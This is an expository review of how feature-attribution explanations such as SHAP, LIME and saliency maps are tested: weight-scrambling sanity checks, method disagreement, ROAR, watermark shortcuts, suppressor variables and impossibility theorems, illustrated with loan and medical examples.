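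Shuffling labels also works for tables. If the small lender reassigned its 26 defaults at random among the 240 customers and retrained its model, newcomers would default about as often as anyone else in the shuffled data. The applicant's SHAP score for job length should then fall from 14.2 points to near zero, usually within five points of it. If the score stayed at 14, it would be describing something other than the model. Passing this test shows that the scores depend on the labels as a whole, but not which customer's label mattered.

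Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If an image contains a single centred object, a random network may well respond to that object, as a trained one should, so similar maps for the two networks would both be correct. They therefore designed tasks with two objects. In one, each image contained an item from a first group, such as a coffee, and an item from a second, such as a baboon, and only the item from the first group determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the coffee, while those of untrained networks highlighted both objects. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that one failure on ordinary photographs should not disqualify a method.

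Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how researchers score the test. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Binder and colleagues prove that unrelated noise brings its expected value close to the minimum, so a map of random dots would get a near-perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Repeating the explanation would expose a method that draws random dots, because the dots would change, but it would not expose a noisy gradient, which is the same in every run.

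Resetting layers may also change the model less than expected, because many image networks contain shortcuts that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay much the same too. They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting feature scores, also treats the scrambling tests as necessary but not sufficient.

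Researchers have repeated the weight test several times in 2026. Every method in *GeoXplain* (2026) passed on Aurora, a weather model, because the maps had almost nothing left in them once the whole network was random. In other repeats, the result depended heavily on the measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method whose maps, after three layers were reset, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, which suggests a clear failure, but an SSIM of roughly 0.5, which suggests a substantial change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, one type of map was almost unchanged by cosine similarity, at 0.963, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

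The measure used to compare maps should match how people will read them. If doctors look at the brightest region, it should measure how much the brightest regions overlap. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also compares each map with the raw input, a useful control that can reveal when a method merely copies the picture. All of these tests require access to the weights or the training process, so an outside auditor needs the developer's help.

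### Comparing methods

Many users run several explanation methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the size of the scores, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features scored highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

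Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the four entries on a form as job length, income, age, savings, and another ranks them as income, job length, savings, age. According to both, job length and income raise the risk.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 2/3 |
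| Rank agreement | Share of the top three in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top three that both contain, with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of selected features (here all four) | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features in the same order | 4/6 |

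They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so random variation between runs explains little of what they found. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

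The gradient methods split into these pairs because the first pair measures only slopes, while the second also accounts for the size of each feature. The same difference appeared with the product of two numbers. Disagreement is more informative when the methods should give the same result, as when KernelSHAP and an exact SHAP calculation use the same baseline. If those two disagree, one of them is wrong or needs more samples.

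Practitioners had no such rule. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The paper also reports that 86% of respondents used arbitrary rules to resolve such conflicts at work or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

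Choosing by intuition is the worst of these habits, because it discards the explanations that could reveal something unexpected about the model. Agreement between methods should also be treated with some caution. *XALIGN* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP with LIME on the German Credit data and finds similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking-account status. It takes this as evidence that the pattern is not a quirk of one technique, but not as proof that what the model learned is correct. The evidence is weaker than three independent confirmations would be, because both versions of SHAP approximate the same Shapley values.

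Explanations can also disagree because of the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions, finds different explanations, and traces the differences to the type of model. A lender that replaces one type of model with another may therefore have to give an applicant new reasons for the same refusal.

### Removing the top features

If a feature was responsible for an output, removing it should change the output, as changing the job length on the refused applicant's form did. When there are more features, the user removes the highest-ranked ones first and checks whether the output changes faster than it would if the same number were removed at random. For images, the user usually covers or blurs the highest-scoring patches. The user can also start from a blurred image and restore the patches from highest score to lowest, which should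 make the output rise quickly.

An image with most of its pixels missing is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network recognised 76.68% of ordinary test photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way recognised 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

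Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them with the average colour.
3. Train new networks on the damaged images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

If a ranking is good, removing the pixels it places highest and retraining the network lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does. On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random removal and no better than an edge detector, although all three had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. SmoothGrad's averaging did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or using their variance, worked far better than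 random removal.

Besides taking computing time, retraining produces new networks, which are not the model that the user wants to explain. Suppose the lender's records contained a second column that always matched job length, but its model read only job length. Deleting job length and retraining would leave the accuracy unchanged, because the new model would use the duplicate, even though job length explains all of the applicant's 25% in the original model. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) found this with real tables. In diabetes data, several features, including income and education, had similar links to the outcome, and removing the top feature often made little difference to the accuracy and once raised it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of duplicates and remove features in stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy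 shows when the last copy has gone.

ROAR tests whether a method finds the information that a network of this type needs. Removing features without retraining tests the user's own model, but on unfamiliar inputs. The two tests can give opposite results, and the results of either can also differ from those of the scrambling test.

| Method | Resetting the weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Blurring the top patches, no retraining (Binder and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) |
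|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed | Worse than Guided Backprop | Worse than chance |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Worse than Guided Backprop | Worse than chance |
| Guided Backprop | Failed | Better than both others | Worse than chance |

Binder and colleagues blurred patches instead of blanking them out, to keep the images closer to real photographs, but they grant that the results still depend on how one alters the image. Guided Backprop may do well in their test because the outlines it traces often belong to the object that the network recognises. It would then be good at finding pixels whose removal weakens the network's prediction, but still useless for discovering that a network has learned something wrong. More recently, two methods in *qZACH-ViT* also did well when the researchers altered the images but, by some measures, hardly responded to scrambled weights, so the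 researchers treat the good results with caution.

For a lender, removing features without retraining the model is usually the practical choice. Filling the gaps with values from real customers gives the model less unusual inputs than leaving them blank, although it can still produce odd combinations. Some replacement values should come from outside the background data that SHAP used, because otherwise the test would partly repeat SHAP's calculation. If, across several kinds of replacement, replacing the highest-ranked features changes the output no more than replacing randomly chosen ones, the ranking does not describe the model.

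A developer can also prepare a model for missing features during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They masked random words during training and had the model fill them in, so masking a word later to test its importance gives the model a familiar kind of input. Its developers report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Models already in use would need new training to benefit from this approach.

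## Testing whether the scores show what the model learned

Removing features tests whether a ranking describes what the model does with an input, not whether the model learned a pattern from its training data. A feature can score highly even when the data contain no pattern linking it to the label. Many users still treat a high score as proof that the model learned one. When a saliency map highlights a watermark, for example, they conclude that the model learned to connect the watermark with the label.

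### The watermark on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides one of the best-known cases for this reading. It compared a neural network with an older type of model. Both were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. The comparison used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The resulting map covered the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the older model it covered the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a photographer's watermark. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

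Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the watermark made the older model much less confident that the picture showed a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the heat map to choose what to cut, but the edits prove that the older model relied on the watermark whether or not heat maps are reliable.

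In another famous case, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Both cases show that a map can mark a shortcut the model relies on, but not that the map would have left the watermark or the snow unmarked if the model had not used it. Testing this requires several models that learned different things about the same watermark.

### One watermark, three training sets

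Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained such models on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a pale, translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the second, half of each did. The third had no watermarks. The watermark could help a model tell dogs from cats only in the first version.

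They tested every model on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested on 80/20 pictures | Tested on 50/50 pictures | Tested on pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
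| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The models trained on the 80/20 pictures had clearly learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark predicted the animal and worst when it did not. The 50/50 models did equally well in every test.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and explained every model's output for both. They used five methods at their default settings: integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients) and Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backprop). For each map they calculated

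relative score = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

ignoring whether scores were positive or negative. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels scored twice as much as the average pixel. These are the averages for the copies with the watermark:

| Method | 80/20 models | 50/50 models | Models trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
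| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε variant | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ variant | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no model | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The same pixels scored between 1.0 and 1.2 on the copies without the watermark. All five methods therefore marked the watermark in all three kinds of model, including models that had never been given a watermarked image before. The edge filter gave similar results without using a model.

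The study also measures how much of the variation in the relative score each factor explains (R²). The presence of the watermark in the picture explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while its role in training, as a clue or as noise, explained 2% or 3%. Someone looking at a map with the watermark highlighted could therefore hardly tell whether the model was using it as a shortcut.

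The 3% covers only the comparison between the 80/20 and 50/50 models. When the models trained without watermarks are included, training explains between 8% and 31%, so the maps do depend on training. But that dependence is of little use for finding shortcuts, because the watermark scored highest in the models trained without it, which could not have learned anything from it. Those scores may still be partly faithful, because the unfamiliar watermark did affect these models. Their accuracy fell slightly when watermarks appeared, from 0.90 to 0.87 on the 50/50 pictures.

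Part of the effect comes from how computers store brightness. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the numbers reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, and the new models were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε variant of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the relative score in all three kinds of model. Gradient SHAP used a baseline of all zeros, which was a black picture before the change and a white one after it. A pale watermark is far from black but close to white, so its pixels differed less from the baseline after the change. A different baseline might therefore have produced different results in the main experiment too.

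In a further experiment, the researchers made brightness itself the shortcut by darkening half the animals and lightening half the vehicles in a collection of 30,000 photographs. The AUROC of models trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once brightness no longer predicted the class. With four of the five methods, the score for lightness followed how bright the picture was, whatever the model had learned. With the fifth, deconvolution, changes in brightness raised the scores only for the models that had learned to use brightness.

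The study is limited to one small type of image network and a watermark that was always conspicuous, and it does not test LIME or data in tables. Clark and colleagues did not control how much information the animals themselves provided, so they cannot rule out that the cat or dog sometimes scored higher than the watermark. They also ignored the sign of the scores, which users often see and which shows whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat".

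The horse pictures also provide some evidence that conspicuousness alone does not determine what a map highlights. The watermark was equally conspicuous in the pictures given to both of the models that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared, but only one model's map focused on it, and the edits confirmed the difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two models were of different types and their maps might have differed for other reasons. A highlighted watermark is a good reason to try cutting it out, but the highlight is little help in predicting the result.

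### Features that cancel noise

A feature can also score highly because the model depends on it, even though the feature is unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but equally common at every age. Because blood pressure also rises with age, a model that reads both features can use age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is high for someone that old.

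In made-up units, let y be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let d be the effect of age on blood pressure. The model reads blood pressure, x₁ = y + d, and age, x₂ = d. Subtracting one from the other gives the right answer every time:

x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y

The table shows six equally common kinds of patient, with SHAP scores that use all six as the baseline.

| Patient | y | Blood pressure x₁ | Age x₂ | SHAP score for blood pressure | SHAP score for age |
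|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, ill | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Young, healthy | −1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +2 |
| Middle-aged, ill | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle-aged, healthy | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Old, ill | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Old, healthy | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Age alone is useless for diagnosis because half the patients of every age are ill. Yet for the young patient who is ill, SHAP ranks age first and gives it a positive score, as if being young were the main sign of the disease. Her blood pressure gets a negative score because it is below the average for all patients, even though it is high for her age.

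Statisticians call a feature like age in this example a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a similar problem with random noise. Plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever its noise was correlated with the noise in the useful feature. Looking only at the top-ranked features does not help, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the useful feature. In an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods also did poorly when suppressors were present.

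Removal tests do not detect the problem. If a tester replaces the young patient's age with the average, the model's output changes from 1 to −1 and the diagnosis flips. Replacing her blood pressure instead changes the output from 1 to 2, and she is still classified as ill. By this test, age therefore matters most. Retraining without age would also make it look important, because the best possible accuracy would drop from 100% to 67%. Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods do better on such tests when they assign importance to suppressors.

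One proposed minimum requirement for any score used to check data or make discoveries is that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it has a statistical link with the label. This rules out suppressors, but it can also rule out features that matter only in combination. For example, when two switches control the same staircase light, you can't tell from one switch's position whether the light is on, but you can from both. A method that met the requirement would have to give both switches a score of zero.

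### True to the model or true to the data

The scores for age in the table correctly describe a model that subtracts age from blood pressure. They mislead only someone who reads them as facts about the disease. If a clerk had entered the wrong age for the young patient, the error could have reversed her diagnosis, and a doctor checking the form would want to know that.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that how SHAP should fill in absent features depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. The usual method, which treats features as independent, suits questions about the model, they write, while the conditional method, which keeps filled-in values consistent with the known features, suits questions about the data.

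To test the usual way of computing scores, they trained a model to predict defaults on real loans. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, in order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with the usual scores than with the conditional ones, which assign some importance to features the model does not use.

Their test of the conditional method used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, trained a model to predict it, and ranked the genes by their scores. Ranking by the conditional scores identified more of the 40 than ranking by the usual scores. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, but the conditional scores also gave credit to the rest of the group. With a different model, which spread its weight across correlated genes, the usual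 scores also spread the credit.

Conditional scores are still not a reliable guide to the data. The simulation had no noise for a suppressor to cancel, because every gene that mattered added directly to the response. For the young patient in the table, conditional SHAP gives age and blood pressure half a point each, even though age has no link with the disease. Wilming and colleagues also found that conditional SHAP gives suppressors a score. Specialists disagree about which version to prefer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one group recommends the usual version for almost all purposes, while another prefers the conditional version for managing financial risk, because the usual version can exaggerate the scores of strongly correlated features.

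Saying that a model "uses" age can mean two things. Changing only the age on the young patient's form changes the output. But if she had really been older, her blood pressure would also have been higher and the output would have stayed the same, because the model uses age to make its diagnosis independent of age. Haufe and colleagues point out that if a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, the score alone does not show an auditor whether the model exploits that attribute or cancels its effect on the other features.

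Researchers often overlook the difference between a model and the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the scores to draw conclusions about the data. Such papers state, for instance, which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

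Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of an effect wrong, although the true relationships were straight lines and the models predicted well. One reason is that a SHAP score combines a feature's effect with the difference between its value and the average. In the table, higher blood pressure always points towards illness, yet the young patient's blood pressure scores −1 because it is one unit below average. Dividing the score by that difference, −1, gives an effect of 1, which is correct for the model. In the simulations, this correction improved the results but did not fully fix them. It also does not remove suppressors such as age, which still gets −1. The researchers advise using the scores only to suggest hypotheses for other analyses to test.

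Methods that remove suppressors need to look at the data as well as the model. One of them, called Pattern, replaces each feature's weight with its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

score of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the table this gives blood pressure a score of 1 and age a score of 0. Pattern works for linear models and gives scores for the model as a whole, not for one patient. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single inputs and more complex models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local explanation such as LIME's and converts the weights in a similar way. After extensive tuning, it gave fewer false scores to suppressors than other methods did on a benchmark with known answers. More simply, anyone with the training data can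 check whether a high-scoring feature has any link with the label on its own. If it has none, it may be a suppressor, or it may help predict the label only in combination with other features, as the switches do.

These methods describe the data, so they would mislead someone who wanted to know about the model. Someone who saw a Pattern score of 0 for age would not learn that a wrong age on the form can change the model's diagnosis.

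### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A watermark is easy to cut out once someone suspects it, but often nobody does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and they ask whether explanations could alert her.

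The team, whose lead author also led the 2018 scrambling tests, built such models on purpose. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. They then added the same mark to test pictures that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the marked class. They classed a model as relying on the mark if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every mark.

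They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution:** plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop.
- **Concept activation:** a method called TCAV, which measures how much a concept that the user has defined, such as "stripes", affects the output.
- **Training-point ranking:** a list of the training pictures that most affected the prediction, calculated with influence functions.

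When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attribution and TCAV could find the tag and the stripes, but both struggled with the blurred background. Training-point ranking also responded to known marks. When a model relied on a mark, more of the top-ranked training pictures contained it, but only if the user chose a test picture with that mark.

Feature attribution also raised false alarms. The researchers used structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Models that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the task and method. Normal models scored between 0.41 and 0.81 on pictures with the same tag. Clark and colleagues' 2026 results fit this pattern, though they used different pictures and mostly different methods.

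An engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. No map can highlight the tag in those pictures, so she would have to notice something else odd about the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could do this. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a model for recognising dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

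| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. But participants who saw the ranked training pictures also gave the normal model a 3, so the pictures made them more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

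Later that year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the explanations contained evidence that people had missed. They trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without for each of three marks: a small square, a stripe and random noise. They then trained another model to look at an explanation and decide which group it came from, and tested it on models it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On pictures of simple shapes, the results were:

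| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training examples | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

The explanations therefore contained evidence of the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see. For the class linked to the mark, the heat maps revealed the shortcut at least 84% of the time even in pictures without the mark. Influential training examples worked best overall, although they had not helped people in the earlier study.

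An engineer who has one X-ray model and doesn't suspect a shortcut could not build such a detector. The detector learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labelled as having the shortcut or not, and every shortcut in that set used the same mark. Whoever trained the detector knew the mark, although the person in the imagined situation did not.

Comparing the heat maps for many pictures at once doesn't require labelled models. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with SpRAy, a method that groups heat maps with similar patterns. It found four groups for the older model's horse pictures. One focused on horses and riders, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the watermark, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A person then has to look at only a few examples from each group.

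SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heat maps by hand. Their neural network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the edges of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers confirmed this by changing how they padded the pictures, which strongly affected the network's output.

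## What can be proved about the limits of feature scores

The watermark and X-ray experiments tested particular methods on particular models, so a better way to interpret the scores might still exist. Proofs can settle whether one does, because they cover every possible interpretation. If the model can be arbitrarily complicated, a score often gives no reliable information beyond the prediction itself. For simple or smooth models, a score can support firm conclusions about the model. But even a perfect explanation of the simplest model does not show how each training example affected it.

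### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender's model reads only income and gives a woman who earns 30,000 a year a 25% risk of default. SHAP compares her with two past customers. One earns 20,000 and has a predicted risk of 20%, and the other earns 60,000 and has a predicted risk of 10%. Their average is 15%, so her income scores +10 percentage points. She wants to know whether a pay rise of 2,000 would lower her risk. Each of these three models fits everything the lender has told her:

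| Model | Risk at 20,000 | Risk at 30,000 | Risk at 60,000 | SHAP score for her income | Risk at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 25% | 10% | +10 | 27% |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 10% | +10 | 23% |
| Third | 20% | 25% | 10% | +10 | 25% |

Between these incomes, each model's output follows a straight line. The score is the same in all three models, even though the pay rise increases her risk in the first, lowers it in the second and makes no difference in the third.

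*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this problem affects every method with two properties. The method must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It must also be linear. In the theorem's sense, this means that if a model simply adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score comes from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a model that adds up functions g₁, g₂ and so on, the two properties together determine the scores:

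score of feature j = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baseline

The score therefore depends only on the function's value at the input and on one average, so it doesn't show whether the function rises or falls near the input. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, one can make the function do either and adjust it elsewhere to keep the average the same. The paper calls such classes "moderately rich", and neural networks easily qualify.

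The formal result concerns any rule h that reads the scores and answers a yes-or-no question about the model, such as "Would a pay rise of 2,000 increase the risk?" The rule may involve chance. Two numbers measure how reliable it is:

sensitivity = lowest probability that h answers "yes", over all models for which "yes" is right

specificity = lowest probability that h answers "no", over all models for which "no" is right

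The theorem states that, for many such questions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A weighted coin that comes up "yes" with probability p reaches p + (1 − p) = 1 without using the scores. No rule can beat it, because the first two models in the table both give the rule a score of +10. If the rule answers "yes" to that score 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time about the first model and 30% about the second, which also adds up to 1.

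The result applies to questions about how a model behaves near an input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what an applicant could change to get a different decision. A small pay rise has no effect on the third model's output, despite the score of +10 for income.

"No better than guessing" here refers to what a user can guarantee for every model in the class. SHAP does not necessarily point the wrong way for half the models that banks use. If most lending models predict lower risk for higher incomes, someone who knows this will usually be right about the pay rise, but because of what they know about lending models. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, whose scores need not add up to the output. A nonzero gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but how small depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

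The lender can answer the woman's question much more easily by entering 32,000 and running the model again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than more elaborate methods. This requires access to the model, which applicants usually do not have.

### What an explanation rules out

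An explanation that doesn't answer the applicant's question could still tell her something else about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examine whether it tells her anything she could not learn from the prediction alone.

They start from what the user already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. This knowledge gives a class F of candidate functions. Learning the prediction f(x₀) for an input x₀ narrows the class, and learning the explanation E(f, x₀) may narrow it further:

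F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

Ruling out some functions is not enough to make an explanation useful, because almost any explanation does that. For example, learning that a tree's gradient is zero excludes trees that have a step exactly at the applicant's income. But a tree with the step one cent away would make the same predictions as an excluded tree for all other applicants. Günther and colleagues therefore compare predictions on other inputs. They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, some function in F_predict produces a combination of predictions that no function in F_explain can produce. If an explanation is uninformative, then for practically any finite list of other applicants, every combination of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still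 possible after it.

Gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function. The proof constructs a function as follows:

1. Take any function g that agrees with the model f at x₀, and any finite sample of other inputs.
2. Draw a ball around x₀ that is small enough to contain none of the sample.
3. Replace g with f near the centre of the ball, and join the two smoothly before the edge.

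The new function has the same output and gradient as f at x₀ and makes the same predictions as g on the whole sample. The gradient at x₀ therefore rules out none of these predictions.

Limiting the steepness of the function does not solve the problem, because the slope can still change very quickly. For example, the function 2x − 0.001·sin(5000x) never differs from 2x by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is −3. Someone who saw only that slope would expect the output to fall as x increases, but it rises over any visible distance.

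SHAP uses the model's outputs farther from the input, yet it also fails if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. To explain the prediction for one applicant, SHAP uses only the overall average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with hers, such as her income combined with another person's age. A deep tree can put each of the other applicants in a tiny region that avoids these inputs, then give them any predictions without changing her SHAP scores. The result holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, although SHAP correctly measures each feature's contribution in such models.

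Strongly linked features add another difficulty. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal in the data. To calculate the scores, SHAP runs the model on combinations in which they differ, which never occur in practice. If the average output is fixed and the model is constant within the cells of a grid, one can choose its outputs for those combinations to produce any desired scores without changing its output for any real case. This gives precise support to Li and Ting's complaint about explaining a model with invented inputs.

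A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input that would receive a different decision, such as "The lender would have accepted you with three years in your job." If it is the closest such input, every input closer to the applicant's must get the same decision as hers. That rules out many functions, so the closest counterfactual is informative even for arbitrary differentiable functions and trees of any depth. Without a guarantee that the counterfactual is the closest, it reveals the decision only at a single point, and a differentiable function could give any decision elsewhere. In practice, software usually finds counterfactuals with a search that does not provide this guarantee.

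Günther and colleagues also study anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "applicants with less than a year in their job", given together with the share of inputs covered by the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
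| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the output changes at a limited rate and the user learns the output at the counterfactual |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
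| Anchor without exceptions | – | Always, for trees |

The negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, so averaging the SHAP scores of 10,000 applicants does not avoid them. But the definition is strict, since an explanation counts only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. A user who thinks very jagged models are unlikely could still learn something about what is probable. Günther and colleagues leave that case for future work.

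### What simple and smooth models allow

For a linear model, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole formula. After the correction that Ragodos and colleagues tested, SHAP scores also give the slope of any feature whose value differs from its average.

The correction can fail when the model is curved. The functions x² and 6x − 2x² both output 4 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so with zero as the baseline, both have a SHAP score of 4 at x = 2. But as x rises above 2, the first function increases and the second decreases.

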